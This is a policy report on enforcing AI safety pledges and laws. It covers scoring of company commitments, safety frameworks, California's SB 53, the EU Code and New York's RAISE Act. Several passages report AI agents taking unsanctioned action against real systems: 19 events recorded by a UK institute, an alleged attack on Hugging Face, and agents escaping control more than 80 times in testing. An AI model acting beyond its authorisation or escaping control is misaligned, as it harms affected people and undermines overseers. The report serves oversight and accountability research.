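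In the meantime, Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said people in the country who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said companies could not postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that offers guidance.

The Danish rules were binding throughout, and a company that labelled its deepfakes was complying with them. But a company that did not label them had almost no chance of being penalised, at least until Denmark had an authority to enforce the rules. A larger maximum fine would have made little difference, because companies were so unlikely to be fined at all.

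The postponement of the high-risk duties gives slow governments more time to prepare for them, but not for the bans and transparency rules, which already apply. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to designate an authority, but such cases usually take years.

### Who holds enforcement powers elsewhere

Schwab and colleagues recorded all 144 authorities named in their documents from 20 jurisdictions. Of these, 48 percent have enforcement powers, 14 percent have powers with significant constraints and 37 percent have none. The remaining two are national legislatures.

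Powers are much rarer among bodies that governments created specifically for AI. Only four of the 31 have them:

- the EU AI Office
- the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in the United Arab Emirates
- the Emirates' Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which dates from June 2026
- the Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner in Kenya, which exists only in a bill

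The percentages imply that about 65 of the other 113 bodies, or 58 percent, have enforcement powers, compared with 13 percent of the AI-specific ones. Most of these older bodies are ministries and sector regulators whose existing duties governments have extended to cover AI. They can fine a bank or a broadcaster, but few have much experience testing general-purpose models.

These counts cover only formal powers. A regulator that has never opened an AI case is counted the same as one that opens ten a year, and a ministry with thousands of employees the same as a small council. The 48 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of authorities that can enforce anything about AI, since some authorities with powers will lack the staff or skill to use them.

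### Evaluation institutes without legal powers

Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have set up an AI safety institute or a similar body. Schwab and colleagues count the EU AI Office among the eleven, and it is the only one with enforcement powers. The other ten measure and advise, and they test models by agreement with the developers.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether evaluators get access, which version of the model they can test and for how long. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators who describe their access as inconsistent and lasting days rather than weeks. If a test reveals a dangerous capability, the institute can tell the developer, advise its government and perhaps publish the result, but it cannot order the developer to fix the model or delay its release.

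Institutes with no power to punish anyone can still discover a lot. In July 2026 one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, published an account of 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, across ten evaluation runs. Governments and other developers could learn from that account.

There are good arguments for keeping testers separate from enforcers. A developer may be more open with an institute that cannot fine it, and the institute can change its methods quickly because it does not have to defend every test in court. Voluntary access also lets a government start testing before its parliament passes a law, as the United Kingdom did.

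A developer can refuse voluntary access when it has most to hide. The models an institute tests may then be safer than those it never sees, so its published results would make the industry look safer than it is. Access can also come late, as when three of four developers had yet to give the British institute the access they had promised around the Bletchley summit.

A legal power can help even if an authority seldom uses it, because companies know that refusing could lead to a formal demand. A regulator could hold this power instead of the testers, and require developers to give access to a government institute that has no powers of its own. The EU's contract with METR partly follows this model, since METR contributes testing methods while the Commission keeps the right to demand access and impose fines.

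## Scoring whether companies kept their voluntary pledges

No authority decides whether companies have kept their voluntary pledges, whereas the AI Office can decide that a company has breached Article 55. Researchers and campaign groups judge the pledges instead. They first have to turn each pledge's wording into questions with definite answers, and their results depend on which questions they ask and what evidence they accept.

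### From a vague promise to 30 questions

The most detailed attempt to score companies on their pledges covers eight commitments they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had published by 31 December 2024.

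The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions taken from the commitments' own wording. Scoring sixteen companies took 480 judgements. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers collected documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company could partly control its score by choosing what to publish.

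In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI proactively. The first four became indicators, but the fifth has no indicator of its own.

Each indicator also needed a test. To pass the first test, a company had to name its trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. The table gives some of the judgements on this commitment.

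| Indicator | Company | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Google | 1 | Trust and safety assessments are part of the process before a model's launch |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Anthropic | 0 | The company aims to accelerate safety work, but nothing shows that it empowers such a team |
| Advance AI safety research | Adobe | 0 | Its research concerned fairness, which the researchers did not count as safety |
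| Advance privacy | Amazon | 1 | It published research on privacy in generative AI |
| Protect children | Meta | 1 | It works with two child protection organisations |

Meta got its point even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that contradicted it. A stricter scorer could fairly have given Meta zero, because the White House never defined what protecting children requires.

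Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 percent. The study calls this substantial agreement, but on yes-or-no questions two people would agree about half the time by luck. Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.51:

(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The whole team settled the other 117 judgements by discussion. That is about seven per company, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

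### The results for 2024

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), and Apple the lowest, with 4 (13 percent). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, whereas the others had had at least fifteen months to publish something. Averages also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
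| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
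| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two averages for the security of model weights because it scores one company, Palantir, inconsistently. In the abstract, Palantir is among eleven companies that scored zero, and the average is 17 percent. In the detailed results, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent. Palantir probably received full marks because it mainly builds on other companies' models, and the researchers gave full marks elsewhere for promises that did not apply to a company. Either way, security has the lowest average of the eight pledges.

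The same rule inflates the highest average. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and automatically received all four watermarking points. The other eight averaged about 84 percent. Automatic points also affect the ranking. Anthropic scored 24 out of 30, or 80 percent, but without the four automatic points it would have 20 out of 26, or 77 percent, the same as Google. It would be better to leave out indicators that do not apply and divide by the number that remain.

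The ranking also depends on how much each commitment counts. Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting counts for more than twice as much as the security of model weights. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, the overall average would drop to 49 percent and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, while the ten other companies averaged 41 percent. Companies could earn two of the information-sharing points through membership, but those points account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

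Early signatories also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. But six of the seven companies in the July group are the forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. The date of signing therefore explains little by itself. The forum's members were mostly large developers with more staff to write safety documents, which could explain both patterns.

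### Later scores

Wang and colleagues' scores cover what companies had published by the end of 2024. More recent studies grade many of the same companies but use other criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave each company a grade from A to F in six areas, based on 37 indicators that they could weight as they chose. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

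The top four companies also did well in the White House study, although OpenAI and Anthropic have swapped places. This does not show that companies became better or worse at keeping their promises, because most of the index covers matters they never promised the White House, such as limits on military use. The experts' individual grades are also confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a result to a single judgement as they can with the 480 yes-or-no scores.

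Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to the overall grade, but it does not explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had not published a safety framework.

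### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to score than the White House commitments because it specifies a document and a deadline, the French summit that began on 10 February 2025. About a month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The xAI document was still a draft.

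Ten of these twelve companies were among the sixteen original signatories. The remaining two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined only days before the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI, the only other companies to join then, had published nothing.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully met their pledges. METR also counts ten of the original signatories, but those are the ones that published a framework. Meta and xAI are on both lists. The Midas Project's figures imply that at least four companies published a framework and still fell short. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic.

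How many companies kept the promise thus depends on how much a framework has to contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks, so it is possible to apply several tests to the same documents:

| Test, as of December 2025 | Companies that pass | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework or some related document | 14 | 70% |
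| Published a framework for severe risks | 12 | 60% |
| The framework sets capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| It also sets conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 30% |

The first row includes IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither document as a full framework. The last two tests are closest to what the companies promised in Seoul, which was to set thresholds and to stop if safeguards fail. But these tests may be slightly too strict, because a company could define an intolerable risk without referring to a model's capabilities.

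A scorer should publish the test along with the result, because this table can reasonably be summarized as showing either that most companies kept their promise or that most broke it, depending on the test.

### The count in late 2026

In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve companies, though xAI's framework was no longer a draft. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. The table gives the latest evidence on those eight.

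| Company | What it had published | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No framework | June 2026 |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | No framework | June 2026 |
| MiniMax and 01.AI | No framework | December 2025 |
| Inflection | No framework | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No framework | December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance | December 2025 |
| Samsung | Framework for AI on devices only | December 2025 |

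Twelve is therefore the best available figure for late 2026, but it could be too low, since six of the eight companies could have published a framework after December 2025. The other two, Mistral and Zhipu, still had none about sixteen months after the deadline.

Mistral released a preview of its largest model in October 2026. It said in the announcement that it was red-teaming the model with security experts, selected partners and state authorities before releasing the weights. This counts towards the promise to test models. The announcement does not mention a safety framework, but that is only weak evidence that Mistral still had none, since a product announcement might leave out an existing one.

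Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded the framework as published and partly implemented in November 2025, but the institute's July 2026 index lists it as not published. METR never listed a framework from Zhipu. The earlier entry probably came from the company, because its wording matches an answer option in the institute's survey of companies. A scorer who cannot link to the document should not count it as published.

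Zhipu and 01.AI have also signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Signatories promise, among other things, to research frontier risks and share their findings with the public. Signing suggests that the companies accept some public commitments on safety, but it does not fulfil their Seoul promise to publish a framework.

### How pledge scores can mislead

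A company with no public evidence may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A developer could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it kept the details secret from thieves. Some secrecy is justified, but each security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

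Recording each promise as kept, broken or unknown is more accurate. If every zero in the White House study meant "unknown", OpenAI would have kept between 25 and 30 of its 30 promises, and Apple between 4 and 30. The wide range for Apple shows how little outsiders could tell about its conduct. Some zeros would still count as broken promises, because in those cases the researchers found evidence and judged it insufficient.

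The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks, so a company has broken its promise if a careful search after the deadline doesn't find its framework.

Yes-or-no indicators also reward companies for doing the minimum. All sixteen White House signatories earned a point for belonging to an AI safety forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and a member that never attended a meeting would score the same as an active one.

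An indicator that sets a high bar can give a company no credit for partial compliance. Amazon had tested its models for several kinds of risk, including security and fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested whether the models could copy themselves. It scored zero for the range of risks covered, the same as a company that had tested nothing. A middle grade would separate the two, but it would also give scorers more to disagree about.

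Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a related project, grades AI companies on openness. To address minimal disclosure, it raised its standard so that companies earn points only for useful information. This makes it harder to earn points with empty statements, but the 2025 scores can't be compared with those from earlier years.

A company can publish a framework without following it. The Future of Life Institute also tries to record whether companies have implemented their frameworks, but its ratings rely partly on what the companies say. In its survey, companies choose the description that fits them best, from "no official Safety Framework published" to "substantially implemented".

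In November 2025, the institute rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented, citing the company's survey response, and called the extent of Meta's implementation unclear. Meta answered the next survey and xAI did not. In July 2026, the institute rated Meta's framework "substantially implemented" and xAI's "in progress". Meta may have made real progress, but the change in ratings could also reflect which company answered the survey.

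Companies can overstate their compliance even when they are sincere. Meta said it had kept the White House promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they read the promise as requiring companies to share more than they make public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

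Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, including four issued between February and May 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so a weaker version does not necessarily break the pledge.

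As with laws, scorers have to judge a company's conduct against the version of the pledge in force at the time. If a company promised in January to pause at a certain threshold, crossed it in March and removed the promise in April, a scorer who read only the April version would miss the breach. Scorers also need to record changes to the pledges separately, because a company that keeps lowering its standards could otherwise get a perfect score.

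A high score does not show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. Every White House signatory reported its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to attract customers. Anthropic had published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit.

### Third-party compliance reviews

Most of these problems arise because scorers see only what companies publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an independent reviewer examine a company from the inside to assess whether it follows its own framework. Banks, airlines and nuclear power plants already undergo similar reviews. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission compliance reviews.

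The reviewer could begin by turning the framework into a list of checks. If a company promises to evaluate every new model before release, the reviewer would need a list of the year's releases, the date of each evaluation and the name of whoever approved each release. A company that released five models but evaluated one only after release would have kept this promise four times out of five. Outsiders could rarely calculate this score, because they seldom know when a company ran its internal tests.

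Reviews may also improve compliance directly. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to their managers. A favorable review could also reassure competitors who might otherwise cut their safety work for fear of falling behind.

The reviewer's access creates a security risk, because a leak could expose weaknesses in the company's defences or help someone steal a model. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties of all kinds at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, limiting each person's access and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These measures also make it harder for the reviewer to find problems.

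Reviews take money and staff time. Managers negotiate the terms, lawyers check what the company can disclose, and engineers attend interviews. Some of these costs are the same whatever the company's size, so they are a bigger burden for small developers than for Google or Microsoft.

The value of a review to the public depends mostly on its design. The paper outlines three levels of ambition, and the first and last differ greatly:

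| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organised | Also internal procedures, interviews, monitoring systems and code |
| Method | Reads the framework as written | Turns it into a detailed set of checks |
| Public disclosure | Only that a review took place | A summary report |
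| Effect of a failure | No delay to any project | Some projects wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would be of little use to someone scoring pledges, because a company could fail it and still truthfully announce that an outside firm had reviewed its safety practices. For a scorer to rely on a review, the public would need at least the overall result, the framework version and a description of the evidence the reviewer saw.

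Even a comprehensive review has limits. The company usually chooses and pays the reviewer, who may hope to be hired again. Employees may keep quiet about problems if they think their managers will find out. A mistaken positive result could also give the public false confidence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) studied twelve frameworks and found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, even a reviewer with full access can describe the safeguards but may have no standard for judging whether they breach the commitment.

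Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a compliance review from an *adequacy review*, which asks whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company that promised very little could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. If a company never published a framework, a compliance reviewer has nothing to check.

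## One duty in four documents: publishing and following a safety framework

At Seoul, companies only promised to publish a safety framework. California has required the largest developers to do so since January 2026, and in the EU it is part of the Code of Practice that accompanies Article 55. Comparing these texts with the Seoul commitments and one company's own framework shows how much of the original promise became law.

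Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a convenient example of a company framework because Anthropic logs every change to it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature's *California SB 53*, 2025).

### The four texts side by side

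| | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | EU Code and Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a framework | The signatories | Anthropic, by its own choice | Signatories of the Code whose models carry systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| What it must contain | Risk thresholds, safeguards and steps to take at a threshold | Public safety goals, and a promise of risk reports every three to six months | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards, responsibilities and forecasts of when models will reach the next tier | The company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use |
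| Who sees it | The public, with exceptions | The public; at least 200 employees see the full risk reports | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions |
| Must the company follow it? | By promise only | By promise only | By promise, with a legal duty to control the risks behind it | Yes, by law |
| How it may change | The company explains the change publicly | The board approves the change and consults an oversight trust | Yearly review, with a log of changes and reasons | Yearly review; the company publishes major changes and its reasons within 30 days |
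| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An outside reviewer, about once a year | The AI Office | The state attorney general |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation | Reputation | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, if the company also breaches Article 55 | Up to $1 million per violation |

The two legal systems cover different companies. The EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's and does not depend on revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to meet Article 55 if it sold the model in the EU, but California would not require it to write a framework. Article 55 does not mention frameworks, so it does not expressly require one from the start-up or from Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

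The documents also differ in who reads the framework. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of adopting it. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral signed the Code but had no public framework in June 2026, so it may have given the AI Office a document that outsiders have never seen. California relies more on public scrutiny, although companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

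California's SB 53 is the only one of the four texts that makes following the framework a legal duty in itself. If a provider in the EU ignored its framework, the AI Office would still have to show a breach of Article 55. But the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to comply with SB 53. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but they graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The company's fullest set of promises is therefore outside the document it wrote for the law. The attorney general could still argue that the voluntary policy counts as a framework under SB 53, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols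 for managing catastrophic risks.

### The promise to hold back a dangerous model

The strictest promise at Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the company's threshold. Suppose a developer has a model that could do the work of its entire research staff, and it cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. A competitor already has a similar model with weak safeguards. The developer's duties depend on the text:

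| Text | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Stop, if the risk is above its own threshold |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Stop, unless it used an exception for careless competitors |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Publish its assessment and reasons, but it need not stop |
| EU Code of Practice | Stop until it determines that the risk is acceptable |
| Article 55 | Reduce the risk; the article contains no explicit ban |
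| SB 53 | Whatever its own framework requires |

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay such a model only while it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither condition is met if even one competitor has such a model and cannot make that case.

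The change is smaller than it first appears. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from version 2.2 in which Anthropic said it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0 made that exception the general approach. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

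The Seoul text contains no exception for careless competitors, so Anthropic now promises less in its own policy than it did at Seoul. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds, and that a company may define intolerable risk in terms of the risk it adds to what already exists. That reading is possible, but it would make the promise much weaker than most readers probably thought it was in 2024.

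The Code preserves the promise most fully. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and if necessary they must restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Anthropic has signed the Code, so a version of the promise still applies to it in Europe. The company still decides what is acceptable, but it has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, define measurable risk tiers and include a safety margin.

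SB 53 does not require such a promise. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, and a company could comply by writing that its chief executive weighs the risks against the benefits. If a company does include a firm promise to stop, however, SB 53 turns that voluntary pledge into a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework.

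### What twelve frameworks promise

SB 53 enforces whatever a company has written, so the content of the frameworks matters a great deal. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks that companies published after Seoul. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

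Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. The result was 54 percent:

| Area | Median | With every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
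| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could copy one another most easily. G42 has a risk committee of senior managers. At OpenAI, a board committee can review management's safety decisions and the full board can reverse them. Nvidia promises regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. That could mean the leaders have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them.

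Even a framework that combined the companies' best practices would be weak in some areas. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

These scores do not measure compliance with any law or pledge. The standard is deliberately ambitious, so a company could score 18 percent and still have kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework. The scores also cover only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a document that reports how a model was tested). SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's grade applies to version 2.2, so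 it does not reflect the changes made in 2026.

### Why "as appropriate" matters in law

Vague wording mostly makes a purely voluntary framework harder to score, but when a law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, such wording can determine whether a breach is possible. For example, a company that writes "we will test every model before release" breaks its framework if it releases one untested model. If it instead writes "we will test models before release as appropriate", it can say that testing was not appropriate in that case, and the state would have to prove that this judgement was unreasonable.

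Stelling and colleagues found this kind of softening when two companies revised their frameworks in 2025:

| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Telling law enforcement about a serious threat | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing | May share unredacted documents with testers |
| Google DeepMind | Its safety case for a model | "will be updated" through testing | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
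| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates" |

SB 53 cannot have directly caused these changes, because both companies made them before the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025. They may have expected such a law or just wanted more flexibility. Still, the examples show how easily a company could reduce its legal risk by replacing "will" with "may".

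To roughly estimate the strength of that incentive, suppose a framework contains 20 firm promises, each with a 5 percent chance per year of a breach that the state can prove. The company should expect one violation a year, at a cost of up to $1 million. If it softened 15 of the promises until nobody could prove a breach, it would expect one violation every four years and save up to $750,000 a year, which is at most 0.15 percent of revenue for any company large enough to fall under the law. The fine alone gives companies little reason to promise less, but a public lawsuit could cost far more, and company lawyers will probably take that into account.

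Careful companies face more danger than the size of the fine suggests. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Under SB 53, a similar delay could count as a violation, though a company that had only promised to test "regularly" would have had no delay to report.

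The Californian law limits this incentive in three ways. A framework has to address all ten topics, so a company cannot leave out a difficult one. A company that makes a major change has to publish its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. None of these rules sets a minimum standard for the promises in a framework. The EU Code goes further because it requires measurable risk tiers, and the AI Office can object that a signatory's framework is inadequate.

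The law firm Steptoe points out that earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits. SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors. Wording would have mattered less if an audit had checked whether a company's safeguards were adequate.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify what they say. It says California still has to settle questions such as how detailed the frameworks should be. Requiring more detail would do more to prevent vague promises than raising the fine, because the state cannot collect a fine for breaking a promise that has no clear meaning.

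### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, in both directions:

| Version | Change | Effect on the promises |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | Dropped the general commitment to stop if safeguards were inadequate | Weaker |
| 3.0, February | Added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Stronger on openness |
| 3.1, April | Clarified the threshold for AI that automates AI research | About the same |
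| 3.2, April | Let the oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3, May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear without technical judgement |
| 3.4, July | Limited the guaranteed audience for full risk reports to 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weaker |
| 3.4, July | Required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report | Slightly stronger |

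Anthropic now promises to disclose more than before but makes fewer promises about what it will refuse to do. Its safety goals are not binding, and Anthropic itself describes them as "public goals" that it will grade itself against. It guarantees an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that passes the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion.

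Stelling and colleagues consider version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework a better way to weaken a promise than the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, because Anthropic published extensive reasons for its changes. A log of changes lets outsiders debate the reasons without first having to discover the change, although the promise is still weaker.

### The first disputes in California

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating triggered extra protections against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities.

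OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained the intended meaning in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-term independence and relied on indirect tests.

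OpenAI kept its promise if its reading of the framework is correct, but if the Midas Project's is, OpenAI breached the framework by releasing the model and then made excuses for it. A court would have to decide how to read an unclear framework, and the law gives little guidance. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would encourage companies to write precisely. But courts are also reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule, and that approach would reward companies for writing vaguely.

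The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty over this release has become public.

The state's first major case followed a more serious event, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

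The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers conduct that breaks other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of people misled, so the penalty for misleading 400 people could reach $1 million. The nuisance claim could lead a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

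For companies that keep their strongest promises in voluntary documents, the suit matters more than the Midas Project's complaint. A state can use general laws against deception to sue over a false safety claim wherever the company made it, so companies gain less from separating a voluntary policy from a legal one. Some pledges therefore carried legal risk before SB 53. However, a prosecutor would have to show that a statement was misleading, which is harder than showing that a company missed a deadline in its framework.

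### What New York's RAISE Act adds

Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish and follow a framework, so a company that already complies in California will have little to add.

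New York's law differs from California's mainly in incident reporting and enforcement. New York requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York is also creating an office for AI oversight in its Department of Financial Services. The state's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

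New York's original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have turned part of the Seoul promise into a rule that companies could not edit, but the final law omits the prohibition. California's law also lost provisions, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. In both states, the duty to describe a safety policy became law more easily than a duty to hold back a dangerous model.

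### Why companies want discretion, and what critics reply

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change in February. Several other companies judge risk partly by what competitors do. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, allows it to consider how much a release adds to the risk that rival models already pose.

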